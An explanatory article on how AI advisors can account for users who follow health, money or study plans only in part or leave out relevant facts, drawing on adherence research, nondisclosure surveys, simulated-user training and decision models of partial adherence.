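# How AI advisors should act when the user's own behavior undermines the plan

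## The problem and its terms

An AI advisor is an AI model that gives people advice and leaves it to them to act on it. People ask for plans to lower their blood pressure, pay off a debt, lose weight or pass an exam. More than 230 million people a year ask chatbots health questions, according to Spivey in *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, an article from Duke University School of Medicine. Most AI advisors are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful in conversation.

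A plan helps only if the person carries out enough of it, and it suits them only if the advisor knew the relevant facts. An AI advisor can rarely be sure of either. People follow plans only in part, for good reasons and bad ones, and leave things out when they describe their lives. Doctors and debt counselors have the same problem, but they can look at a pill box or a bank statement, while an AI advisor often has only a few lines the user typed.

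### One case, two errors

Suppose a user writes that they take two drugs for high blood pressure, an ACE inhibitor and a calcium-channel blocker, and that neither is working. Both are common first choices, and the user asks what to try next. They have not mentioned that they skip the tablets on many days because the ACE inhibitor gives them a dry cough and the calcium-channel blocker makes their ankles swell. The drugs may work well, but nobody can tell because the user has never taken either of them regularly.

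A model might reply that two drugs often fall short and that the user should ask their doctor about a stronger one, or a third. This is mostly sound as general medicine. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, has doctors offer a third drug when two have not brought blood pressure down. But NICE also has them discuss, before each such step, whether the person is taking the medicine as prescribed, and the model left that out. The user would then have another tablet that they may also skip, perhaps with side effects of its own. Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke, has analyzed 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. Spivey's account of her work describes the same weakness, that answers can be technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context. In this error, called ignoring, the model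 advises as if the person will follow the plan in full and has given a complete account.

Another model might open by lecturing the user that blood-pressure drugs only work if taken every day, and that they should set an alarm and take their health seriously. The model has guessed correctly that the user is skipping tablets, but an alarm helps people who forget, and this user has not forgotten. The lecture also gives the user less reason to mention the cough. Presuming is the error of treating a person as nonadherent or untruthful without adequate evidence about that person, even if the guess turns out to be right. The same lecture could go to a user who takes every tablet and whose blood pressure stays high because of a kidney disorder.

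General statistics don't help much in choosing between these replies. Using tests for the drugs in blood or urine, Faconti, George and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Investigation and management of resistant hypertension* that around half of people whose blood pressure seems to resist treatment are nonadherent. Most of those patients take three or more drugs, so the share may differ for someone taking two. But if it is anywhere near half, a model that always assumes full adherence and a model that never does will both be wrong about many users.

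A better reply is short. The model could say that before anyone adds a drug, it helps to know how the current ones are going, since tablets like these give some people a cough or swollen ankles and many people find them hard to take every day. It then asks on how many days in the past week the user took both, and whether anything about them has bothered the user. It can also explain that if the user took both every day, a third drug is reasonable to raise with the doctor, and that if side effects got in the way, the doctor can often swap the drug. NICE recommends angiotensin receptor blockers, a related class, for people who cannot tolerate an ACE inhibitor because of cough, and a diuretic for people whose calcium-channel blocker causes swelling.

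A clinician who follows NICE would ask every patient this question at this point, even the most careful, so asking it accuses nobody. Asking also allows for the possibility that the model is wrong about the cause. *Renal denervation beyond resistant hypertension*, a review of a catheter treatment for high blood pressure, cites trials in single patients and trials that restart a suspect drug. In these trials, many of the symptoms that people blamed on the drug also appeared on placebo.

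### Three situations that need different handling

The user in the blood-pressure case has left out something they did and will probably do it again. There may also be a circumstance they don't realize is relevant. In other cases these three problems occur separately, which makes it easier to see why one remedy won't work for all of them.

Suppose someone asks for a plan to save $6,000 in a year and mentions that their last three budgets failed by the second month. The advisor already has reason to assign a low follow-through probability (the chance that the person carries out a given step) to a manual transfer of $500 every month. It should account for this when choosing a plan, perhaps by suggesting a smaller transfer that the bank makes automatically. Asking more about how serious the person is would add little.

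A dieter reports eating 1,500 calories a day for six weeks without losing weight. They have not logged or mentioned their weekend drinks and takeout, which they would rather not discuss. The behavior that undermined the plan has already happened, and the user knows about it. If the advisor cuts the target to 1,200 calories, it will be basing the new target on a false figure. Replying that the numbers cannot be right would more or less call the user a liar. The advisor needs to ask a question that the user can answer without embarrassment.

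A student asks how to revise for a chemistry exam and gets a timetable with three hours of work each evening. The student works late shifts at a warehouse four nights a week, but did not mention them because they seemed irrelevant to a question about chemistry. The advisor has to ask specifically which hours are free and how tired the student is by then. Reassurance will not bring out this information, since the student is not ashamed of the job, and "is there anything else I should know?" probably won't either.

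The user with the two drugs could also be in the student's position. The American Heart Association's guideline on high blood pressure (2025) lists ibuprofen and similar painkillers as weakening any blood-pressure drug, because they make the body retain sodium. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a bad knee and doesn't mention it isn't hiding anything.

Nondisclosure, which covers both the dieter and the student, means leaving out a relevant fact, either on purpose or because the person does not see its relevance. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a set of Google studies in which people asked chatbots their own health questions, distinguishes these causes when it mentions details a person "may not volunteer or know to share." Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*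 (2026) cites research on 35 consultations in UK general practice, in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. The others often left out a worry about a possible diagnosis or something about their social circumstances.

Patients' reasons for leaving concerns unspoken vary more than the word "hiding" suggests. In *MedConceal*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2026) built test cases from health questions posted on a Reddit forum and sorted the unspoken concerns into four kinds: mistaken beliefs about a treatment; fear or shame; trouble understanding the doctor or explaining oneself; and practical concerns about the cost of care, insurance, transportation, or time off work.

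Many missing facts are contextual factors, meaning circumstances of a person's life that decide whether a plan suits them, such as cost, shift work or caring for a parent. A contextual red flag is a sign that such a circumstance may be involved, such as missed appointments or a treatment that has stopped working. The opening message in the blood-pressure case is therefore a red flag. Probing means asking a question to bring out a fact that the person has not offered.

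### From compliance to adherence

People in medicine have long argued about what to call the gap between what a doctor advises and what a patient does, and the choice of word implies a view about who decides.

Chapman and Chan (2025), in *Medication nonadherence*, trace the worry that patients won't follow their treatment to Hippocrates, who warned physicians around 400 BC that patients often lie about having taken their medicines. For most of the time since, physicians treated nonadherence as a fault in the patient. In 1882 the bacteriologist Robert Koch called tuberculosis patients who did not follow instructions "vicious consumptives" (Vrijens, De Geest and colleagues, 2012, *A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications*).

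Systematic research on whether patients follow medical advice began in the 1970s at McMaster University in Canada, where it was called compliance research. Sackett and Haynes, who led it, defined compliance in 1976 as the extent to which the patient's behavior "coincides with the clinical prescription," and one version of the definition adds "regardless of how the latter was generated." On this view, the doctor decides and the only open question is whether the patient obeyed. *Improving adherence with eye medication*, a guide for eye-care workers, warns that staff who think in terms of compliance may blame or shame people who do not use their medication.

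Adherence gradually became the preferred term. In 2003 the World Health Organization defined it as the extent to which a person's behavior corresponds with "agreed recommendations" from a health care provider. The clinician still makes the recommendation, but patients can be nonadherent only to recommendations they have accepted. Vrijens and colleagues see a drawback in this definition, because researchers must now measure the agreement as well as the behavior, and it is not obvious how to combine the two measurements. They return to defining adherence as taking medicines "as prescribed," which they divide into starting, keeping to the regimen, and stopping. The division also works outside medicine. A saver who never opens the account needs different help from one who misses every third transfer.

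The term "concordance" came from a working group that the Royal Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain assembled in 1995. It means that a doctor and patient, who may have different views, work out a treatment they both accept. Strictly, the term describes their conversation and not whether the patient then takes the medicine, so a patient can agree completely to a plan and still forget it. NICE notes, in an appendix to its guideline on medicines adherence, that the meaning later widened to include support for taking medicines, and that concordance may not improve adherence.

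Concordance never spread far, as Chapman and Chan observe. *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, an interview study with gastroenterology staff, found that they widely regarded compliance as outdated and paternalistic, considered adherence the most acceptable of the three words, and rarely used concordance. With patients, they seldom used any of the three and preferred plain phrases such as "medication taking," which an AI advisor would do well to use too. *Adherence to Oral Nutritional Supplements*, a review of studies on nutritional drinks and similar products, found that compliance was still widely used in that research, especially in clinical trials, where researchers want to know what a product does under the best conditions.

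For AI advice, it is most useful to define adherence as the degree to which a person follows a plan they have agreed to. A user who reads a model's diet plan and closes the page has not agreed to it, so it makes no sense to call them nonadherent the next day. Nonadherence is intentional when the person chooses to depart from the plan, as the user with the cough did, and unintentional when they forget, misunderstand or lack the means to follow it. Chapman and Chan stress that the same person's adherence varies between treatments and over time, which is a reason for an advisor not to treat nonadherence as a fixed trait after one bad month.

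This definition goes with shared decision-making, in which the advisor brings options and evidence and the person brings aims and circumstances. Paternalism is interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. For example, an advisor would be paternalistic if it didn't mention the most effective treatment because it expected the user to fail at it. Theories of paternalism differ on when this might be justified.

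### How researchers train and test advisors

Developers cannot easily test thousands of draft replies on real patients, so much of the research uses simulated users. A simulated user is a language model that researchers instruct to play a person, with set facts and rules for revealing them.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, gives an example close to the blood-pressure case. Wendi, a simulated patient, is 33, has swollen lips and suspects an allergy. Two weeks earlier she started lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor that can cause this kind of swelling. Her instructions are to be polite and terse. If the model playing the doctor asks about her medicines, she mentions "a blood pressure pill" without naming it. She gives the name only if the doctor asks for the exact name or class, not in answer to general questions about her history. In the sample conversation,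 the model asks for the name and how long she has taken the pill, then correctly identifies the drug as the cause.

Han and colleagues use a less mechanical rule. Their program scores each of the clinician's messages for qualities such as responsiveness to emotion, and marks a hidden concern as revealed once there is enough evidence of good questioning. Both designs still depend on someone deciding what counts as a good question. A real Wendi might name the pill at once, or not know what it is called. Suh, Raj and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) that role-playing models tend to be more cooperative and better organized than people.

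An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)* defines the judge's verdict as a score, a label, a ranking or a written explanation. The judge usually has more information than the model it grades. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the judge reads the simulated user's underlying goal, which the assistant has to work out from the conversation. Wendi's judge has the whole case file, including the lisinopril, so it can mark down a model that never asked about the drug.

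Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its many attempts and adjusting it so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Liévin and colleagues let a conversation run to as many as 60 messages, then combine the judge's marks and any penalties into one score between −3 and 3. If the judge rewards plans that look good without checking whether the simulated user could follow them, training can teach the model to ignore the user's behavior. Rewarding every suspicion of a skipped tablet can just as easily teach the model to presume that users aren't following the plan.

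## How often people depart from plans and leave facts out

How much an advisor should allow for skipped tablets and missing facts depends partly on how common they are. The most quoted figure comes from *Adherence to long-term therapies* (Sabaté, 2003), a World Health Organization (WHO) report that put average adherence among people with chronic diseases in developed countries at 50%. Later studies also found that the problem is large, but their figures vary widely with the illness and with how researchers define and measure a departure from the plan.

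### Adherence to long-term treatment

Sabaté's 50% figure comes from two reviews, from 1978 and 2001, and rates for individual countries and illnesses can be far from it. In the United States, 51% of patients treated for high blood pressure kept to their treatment, compared with 27% in the Gambia. For depression, the range was 40% to 70%. An average of 50% could also mean either that half the patients take all their tablets and the rest take none, or that everyone takes every other tablet. An advisor would need a different plan in each case.

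Average adherence differs between reviews. *Adherence with Drug Therapy in Pregnancy* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 569 studies of medical treatment, in which adherence averaged 75.2% and ranged from 4.6% to 100% in single studies. Sabaté's estimate may differ from this average partly because it covers only chronic disease. *Medication non-adherence in depression* pools 11 studies and reports that 42% of patients were nonadherent. Chance could explain only about 1% of the variation between those studies, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular group of patients.

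Chapman and Chan report that about a fifth of patients never start their treatment. Of those who do, 30% to 50% don't take the medicine as prescribed, and in some conditions 80% to 100% have stopped by the end of a long follow-up. In one study of a lung cancer drug, patients took 98% of their doses at the beginning, yet nearly half had stopped taking it after about two months. Chapman and Chan suspect that the usual estimate of 30% to 50% nonadherence is too low, because most studies include only people who are still on the treatment. On this evidence, how well a user follows a plan in the first week is a poor guide to whether they will still be following it in the third month.

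The figures for medicines may overstate how well people follow broader plans. Sabaté reports that fewer than 2% of American adults with diabetes did everything that the American Diabetes Association recommended. Diabetes care involves diet, blood sugar checks, foot care and eye examinations as well as tablets. A budget or a revision timetable also has many parts, so it may be closer to diabetes care than to a daily pill, although the 2% figure can't be assumed to hold for either.

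### Why the measures disagree

Asking people is the cheapest way to measure adherence, and usually the only one open to an AI advisor. It can also reveal why someone missed a dose, which pharmacy records don't show. But people forget, misunderstand what the doctor told them to do, or want to make a good impression, and their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Chapman and Chan cite a US study of people taking drugs to prevent HIV, in which urine tests indicated that 12% to 15% of those who said they took every dose had not. People mostly err by overstating their adherence. According to Sabaté, patients who admit to not following advice tend to describe their behavior accurately, while those who deny it do not. An advisor can therefore put more trust in "I skip it most weekends" than in "I take it every day."

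Pharmacy refill records put an upper limit on how much of a medicine someone has taken. Someone who collects 90 daily tablets over 120 days cannot have taken more than three quarters of their doses, unless they also use another pharmacy. They may have taken far fewer, since the records only cover what they collected.

An electronic pill bottle records the date and time of each opening. Chapman and Chan consider such monitors the nearest thing to a gold standard for day-to-day use, though the devices cannot confirm that anyone swallowed the tablet. People may also take their medicine more reliably when they know a device is recording them. The monitors are expensive, and *How to Screen for Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Therapy* adds that they usually track only one medicine.

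A drug assay is a laboratory test of blood or urine for a drug or what the body turns it into. *How to Screen* recommends assays as the most robust method of checking whether patients take their blood-pressure drugs, but assays can be wrong in both directions. *Evaluation of the dose-related concentration approach in therapeutic drug monitoring* explains that the body breaks some drugs down almost completely before they reach the urine, so a test for the original drug can make an adherent patient look nonadherent. Other drugs leave the body so slowly that they still show up in someone who takes them irregularly. A patient who takes the tablets only on the morning of the appointment will probably pass too.

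Even with perfect instruments, researchers would disagree about what counts as a departure. Chapman and Chan describe a group of heart transplant patients in which 37.9% did not take their immunosuppressants as prescribed. Of all the patients, 17.3% had missed doses and 26.2% had taken them at the wrong time (some did both). In many studies, a patient counts as adherent at 80% of doses or more, but the thresholds that researchers have tied to health outcomes range from 46% to 92%. It is more useful for an AI advisor to know which part of the plan a person tends to miss, and whether that part matters, than whether the person passes a threshold.

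### Reasons for departing from a plan

A person who forgets every third tablet and a person who skips every third tablet because of a cough have the same adherence rate. The health psychologist Rob Horne divides the causes of nonadherence into practicalities and perceptions. Practical problems such as cost, access or forgetfulness mostly lead to unintentional nonadherence, while a person's beliefs and feelings about the treatment mostly lead to intentional nonadherence.

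In Horne's account of intentional nonadherence, people weigh how much they believe they need a treatment against their concerns about it. High blood pressure is a difficult case because it causes few symptoms. A person who skips a tablet feels no worse, and may feel better without the cough the drug can cause. Given what they believe, skipping it is a reasonable choice. An advisor would have to find out whether the person doubts they need the drug, which calls for an explanation, or dislikes its side effects, which may call for a different drug.

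Chapman and Chan's review broadly supports Horne. They found that demographics, personality and the features of an illness poorly predict nonadherence, but that beliefs about the treatment and the illness often drive it. Patients who stop taking a medicine have often thought carefully about it, and side effects are most likely to make them stop when nobody warned them to expect any. It is harder to establish whether beliefs cause the behavior, because 15 of the 19 studies in *The influence of patients' beliefs about medicines*, a review of research on older adults, measured both at a single point in time. Someone may decide that they never needed a drug only after they have stopped taking it.

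Practical causes can be just as strong. At a hospital in Lagos, dermatology patients did not collect 72% of their prescribed creams and other topical medicines, and more than half of the patients who had not collected a medicine gave cost or lack of stock as the reason. The two kinds of cause also overlap. Chapman and Chan point out that people who struggle to pay for medicine may also be more prone to depression, which is itself linked to missed doses. The distinction seems to apply to other plans, though the research on it is medical. One saver might miss a transfer because their wages came late, and another because they doubt that an emergency fund is worth giving up a vacation.

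### When treatment seems not to work

Doctors call high blood pressure resistant when it stays above target despite prescriptions for at least three drugs, including a diuretic. They call the resistance apparent until they have ruled out other explanations, such as skipped tablets or a badly taken reading. *Resistant hypertension*, a consensus document from the Korean Society of Hypertension, cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 71,353 such patients, in which the average rate of nonadherence was 37%. In this group, indirect methods such as questionnaires and refill records pick up about half as much nonadherence as direct methods, which are assays or watching patients take their tablets. The averages were 20% in studies that used indirect methods and 46% in those that used direct ones. A second meta-analysis, cited in *Rethinking Resistant Hypertension*, found 25% with indirect methods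 and 44% with direct ones.

These rates don't apply to everyone with high blood pressure. *Measuring adherence to antihypertensive medication using an objective test in older adults* cites a study of 228 people with diabetes in English general practice, where objective testing found that only 8% were nonadherent. Even among patients with apparently resistant blood pressure, a study in Irish general practice found that 24% were partly nonadherent and 2% completely so. An AI advisor that relied on the figure of nearly half from specialist clinics and assumed that anyone who mentioned blood-pressure tablets was nonadherent would be wrong most of the time.

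Gupta, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *Biochemical Screening for Nonadherence Is Associated With Blood Pressure Reduction*, looked back at 166 patients from two specialist clinics, in Leicester and Prague, whose tests had failed to detect at least one of their prescribed drugs. Before the test, none had admitted to missing their medicines. The Leicester patients had been prescribed a median of four blood-pressure drugs, compared with two for patients at the same clinic whose tests found all their prescribed drugs. Doctors may have kept adding drugs to make up for the ones patients weren't taking. Four drugs may also be harder to keep up with than two.

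Doctors then discussed the results with each patient. In Leicester the discussion was meant to cover the number of drugs, practical difficulties, and the beliefs about need and harm that Horne describes. Thirty of the Leicester patients had a second test. The median number of drugs in their urine rose from one to three, and their systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by about 20 points, although the number of drugs prescribed stayed the same. In Prague the fall was about 33 points. The study had no control group, and people who see a specialist because of a very high reading tend to have a lower one later even without intervention. But the Leicester patients whose tests improved most also had the largest falls, which suggests that taking the drugs helped lower their pressure. Rabbitt, Curneen and colleagues (2024), in *Chemical adherence testing in the clinical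 management of hypertension*, nonetheless say it is still an open question whether such testing is useful and acceptable.

Doctors often step up treatment without dealing with missed doses. Meddings, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Physician assessments of medication adherence and decisions to intensify medications*, studied 1,064 US veterans with diabetes and high blood pressure. According to pharmacy records, 211 of them had been without their blood-pressure medicine for at least a fifth of the previous year. Clinicians added a drug or raised a dose for 46% of these patients. They often failed to recognize nonadherence, but even when they suspected it was serious, they stepped up treatment just as often as they did for other patients.

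Meddings and colleagues recorded the doctors' decisions but not the patients' outcomes, so the harm has to be inferred. A patient who doesn't take the new drug either is no better off, and the doctor has another apparent treatment failure to explain. A patient who suddenly starts taking everything, perhaps after a scare, gets a combined dose that the doctor chose using readings from when the patient wasn't taking all the drugs. *Adherence with Drug Therapy in Pregnancy* lists unnecessary investigations and dose changes that lead to toxicity among the consequences of nonadherence.

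### What patients leave out

*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) presents the fullest evidence on withheld facts. It reports two online surveys with a total of 4,510 US adults. One recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the other used a commercial panel of people aged 50 and over. Both asked whether respondents had ever avoided telling a health care provider any of seven things.

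| What the person avoided telling | Mechanical Turk (average age 36) | Panel aged 50 and over (average age 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| Did not understand the instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Did not take a prescription medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Took a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
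| Took someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

In the Mechanical Turk sample, 81.1% of people had withheld at least one of these, as had 61.4% of the older panel. People hid their disagreement with the advice, or their failure to understand it, more often than any bad habit. An advisor that watches only for embarrassing behavior would miss the user who appears to accept a plan they think is wrong or have not understood, and who will probably not follow it.

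People could tick several reasons for each fact they had withheld. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured (82% of the time in the Mechanical Turk sample and 64% in the older panel), followed by not wanting to hear how harmful the behavior was (76% and 61%). Embarrassment came next. About a third of the time people ticked "I didn't think it mattered," which is closer to the case of the student who never mentions the night shifts. In the Mechanical Turk sample, people ticked not wanting to take up more of the provider's time for nearly half of the withheld facts. That reason should matter less with a chatbot, and perhaps fear of judgment does too, but Levy and colleagues asked only about human providers.

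Neither sample was random, so the percentages are not estimates for the US population. "Ever" also covers a single lapse years ago, so the totals are a poor guide to any one conversation. Other features of the survey lower the figures. Some respondents may not have admitted withholding information, and the percentages include people who had nothing to hide, such as those who exercise every day. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) used the same surveys but counted only people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Of these, 47.5% in the Mechanical Turk sample and 40.0% in the older panel had kept at least one such experience from a clinician. Neither survey captures people who never realized that a fact was relevant, because the question was about *avoiding* telling.

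### Wrong predictions about oneself

Even a user who hides nothing may misinform an advisor, because people are bad at predicting what they will do. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit, and lost about $600 each over their membership.

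Gym members on monthly contracts paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had signed up for a full year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people were overconfident about their future self-control, both in going to the gym and in getting around to canceling. Some members may have chosen a flat fee to push themselves to go, but that doesn't explain the monthly members' longer stays as well.

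Strengthening people's intentions changes their behavior less than it changes their intentions. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. When a user says "yes, I can do three hours every evening," that is some evidence that they will, but an advisor should discount it, especially when the user's own record suggests otherwise.

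### How far people follow AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, of whether people act on a chatbot's advice. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% reported following it.

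The share of people who reported following the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the model had personal details about them. This is a small gain, though the details came from questionnaires and not from questions the model asked. The intention people stated right after the conversation strongly predicted whether they later reported following the advice, so it is still worth asking about. But at the follow-up, people who had received personal advice had no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

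The 75.6% is self-reported, so it has the same weaknesses as self-reports in medicine. A person can also honestly claim to have followed advice after acting on one suggestion out of five. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring how much people changed their choices after seeing advice. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a small cash bonus that depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI model and could revise their own. A random half saw an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest saw a cautious one from GPT-4o.

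Choi and colleagues scored each person's final portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The gap between the two groups would have been 1 if everyone had copied the advice and 0 if everyone had ignored it, and the actual gap was 0.37. For example, the aggressive recommendation put 30% into one very high-risk product, and the cautious one put in 5%. If holdings of that product had matched the overall result, the two groups would have differed by about 9 percentage points instead of 25.

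81% of people changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation, but only about halfway. This helps interpret the 75.6% in the UK trial, since a large majority of people may act on AI advice while carrying out much less than all of it. The Korean participants also only had to type new numbers into a table, minutes after seeing the advice. People following a plan that takes effort every week have many more chances to fall short.

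Explaining the advice made no reliable difference in the pension experiment, where some participants saw a short rationale and others saw only the numbers. How good an explanation is may matter more than whether there is one. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on moral questions in which people adopted an AI model's advice less often when the model justified it badly.

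Some of the Korean participants also misjudged their original portfolios. After making their final choice, 27% said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one. Choi and colleagues calculated that this was true of about 3%. The people who believed it changed their portfolios as much as everyone else did, but less of the change was in the recommended direction.

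## Choosing the best advice when it will be followed only in part

The best plan for someone who will follow it completely can be a bad one for someone who carries out only part of it, as the pension savers did. An advisor deciding what to recommend therefore has to consider how likely the person is to stop partway and where stopping would leave them.

### When an ambitious plan is worth the risk

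Suppose someone has a car loan and an emergency fund. An ambitious plan is to pay off the loan now with the whole fund, then rebuild the fund with the money that used to go to loan payments. If they finish, the result is worth 10 on some scale. If they stop rebuilding halfway, they have to put the next boiler repair on a credit card, and the result is worth −8. A modest plan is to keep the fund and pay slightly more than required on the loan each month. This result is worth 4, and we assume for simplicity that anyone can carry out the plan.

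If p is the probability that the user finishes the ambitious plan, the plan's expected value is 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8. This is more than 4 only if p is above two thirds. For someone with an even chance of finishing, the plan is worth 1.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm stopping partway does. If abandoning the ambitious plan did no harm, that plan would be the better choice for anyone with more than a 40% chance of finishing it. An advisor often knows more about this harm than about the person's willpower. It can tell from general knowledge that an empty emergency fund is dangerous and that a half-finished language course is not.

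### What a truthful answer is worth

Suppose that half of the people who ask have a 90% chance of finishing the ambitious plan, the other half have a 40% chance, and the advisor cannot tell them apart. The ambitious plan is worth 8.2 to the first group and −0.8 to the second, an average of 3.7. The modest plan is worth 4, so it is the best single recommendation.

If the advisor knew each person's chance, it could recommend the ambitious plan to those with a 90% chance and the modest plan to everyone else. The average would rise to 6.1. Asking people their chance would therefore gain 2.1 per person if they answered truthfully, minus the burden of asking, such as the time and patience it takes.

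An advisor can make two main errors in this example. If it ignores the problem, it recommends the ambitious plan to everyone, expects 10 and gets 3.7. If it presumes everyone will fail, it does a little better on average, but each person with a 90% chance of success ends up 4.2 worse off.

People's answers are not always accurate, as the gym members' contracts suggest. If half of the people with a 40% chance of finishing say they are sure to finish, and the advisor believes them, the average falls to 4.9 and asking the question adds only 0.9. If seven in eight of them say so, asking adds nothing.

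A question is also useless if no answer would change the advice. If the two chances had been 90% and 70%, the ambitious plan would have suited everyone. An advisor should ask the question if the plausible answers fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Plans with several steps

Most plans involve a series of decisions, and people may follow the advice on some and not on others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. It consists of:

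- states, which are the situations a person can be in;
- actions, which are what they can do in each state;
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state;
- a reward for each move;
- a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less (a reward t periods away is multiplied by λ to the power t).

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and its return is the expected total of the discounted rewards. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use two policies. One is the algorithm's advice, π_alg, and the other is what the person does without advice, π_base. At each step the person follows the advice with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they usually do. The result is the effective policy:

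π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

Most algorithms look for the advice with the highest return when θ is 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the advice whose effective policy has the highest return at the person's actual θ.

### How half-followed advice can be worse than none

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate the difference with an abstract five-state example whose numbers fit a story about debt. A person has a loan and leaves the automatic repayments running until it is paid off. In every period after that, the person receives a reward of 1 for being free of debt.

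The advisor recommends moving the debt to a credit card with a temporary zero interest rate, then paying off the card before the rate goes up. Moving the debt brings a small immediate gain of 0.1, but this person habitually pays only the minimum on credit cards, which would leave them stuck in debt with a reward of 0 forever. The habit has done no harm so far because they have never moved a loan to a card. The advisor also tells them to cancel the automatic repayments, assuming that the debt has moved.

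With a discount factor of 0.5, the usual behavior returns 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, which adds up to 0.5. The gain of 0.1 comes one period in, so it is worth 0.05. Following all the advice therefore returns 0.55. If the person follows each piece of advice half the time, four outcomes are equally likely.

| Moves the debt to the card? | What the person does next | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, as advised | Pays off the card, as advised | 0.55 |
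| Yes, as advised | Pays only the minimum, out of habit | 0.05 |
| No, out of habit | Cancels the loan repayments, as advised | 0 |
| No, out of habit | Keeps repaying the loan, out of habit | 0.5 |

The average is 0.275, little more than half of what the person would have had without advice. The advice and the old routine each work well when the person sticks to one of them, but mixing them works badly because each leads the person into a situation that the other handles badly. In this example, the advice leaves the person worse off at every adherence level between 0 and 95%.

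The advisor could easily avoid some of the loss by telling the person to keep up the loan repayments until the debt had moved. The third outcome would then return 0.5, and the average would rise to 0.4. An AI advisor can do the same by saying what to do if the user has not managed an earlier step. But an average of 0.4 is still less than the 0.5 from carrying on with the loan, which remains the best advice unless θ is above 0.9.

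The damage can also be much larger. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove (Proposition 4.1) that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount M, there is a decision problem in which partly following the advice that would be best under full adherence leaves the person at least M worse off than their usual behavior. The proof uses the same example and moves the discount factor λ toward 1, which gives more weight to future time stuck in debt. At half adherence, the loss is 0.225 when λ is 0.5, about 4 when λ is 0.9 and about 49 when λ is 0.99. The most the person could gain from the advice stays below 0.1 throughout.

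The proposition establishes that such problems exist but doesn't show how common they are. In less extreme simulations, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found smaller losses that depended on what the person did when not following the advice. One simulation had five levels of illness, a risk of death, and a choice between low, medium and high doses of a drug. If the advice was always followed, the best policy was a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three.

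If a person otherwise always took the low dose, giving this advice without allowing for adherence lost up to 6.52% of the achievable return, and the advice was the best available only when θ was at least 0.82. If the person otherwise always took the high dose, the loss was almost zero, and the advice remained the best available down to a θ of 0.20. Asking users what they do now may therefore be as useful as asking whether they will be able to follow the advice.

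### When partial adherence does not change the advice

An advisor can sometimes recommend the same thing however closely the person will follow it, for example when each decision is beneficial on its own and doesn't affect later ones. Someone who is advised to eat vegetables with dinner every evening but does so only half the time gets roughly half the benefit, and skipping some evenings doesn't make any other advice better for them.

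Adherence also makes no difference to the choice if people follow a plan either completely or not at all. In the debt example, a person with an equal chance of doing everything or nothing has an expected return of 0.525, the midpoint between 0.55 and 0.5, so the advice helps them. Someone who follows each step half the time gets 0.275, which is worse than doing nothing. Both people have the same average adherence, so an average such as the World Health Organization's 50% isn't enough to determine which plan to recommend.

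Advisors don't need a precise estimate of θ either. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice changes only when θ crosses certain thresholds. If θ is close enough to 1, the advisor can treat it as 1. They also prove that advice chosen for the correct θ never leaves the person worse off, on average, than their usual behavior would, and that its return never falls as θ rises. Helping people follow through can therefore still improve their results.

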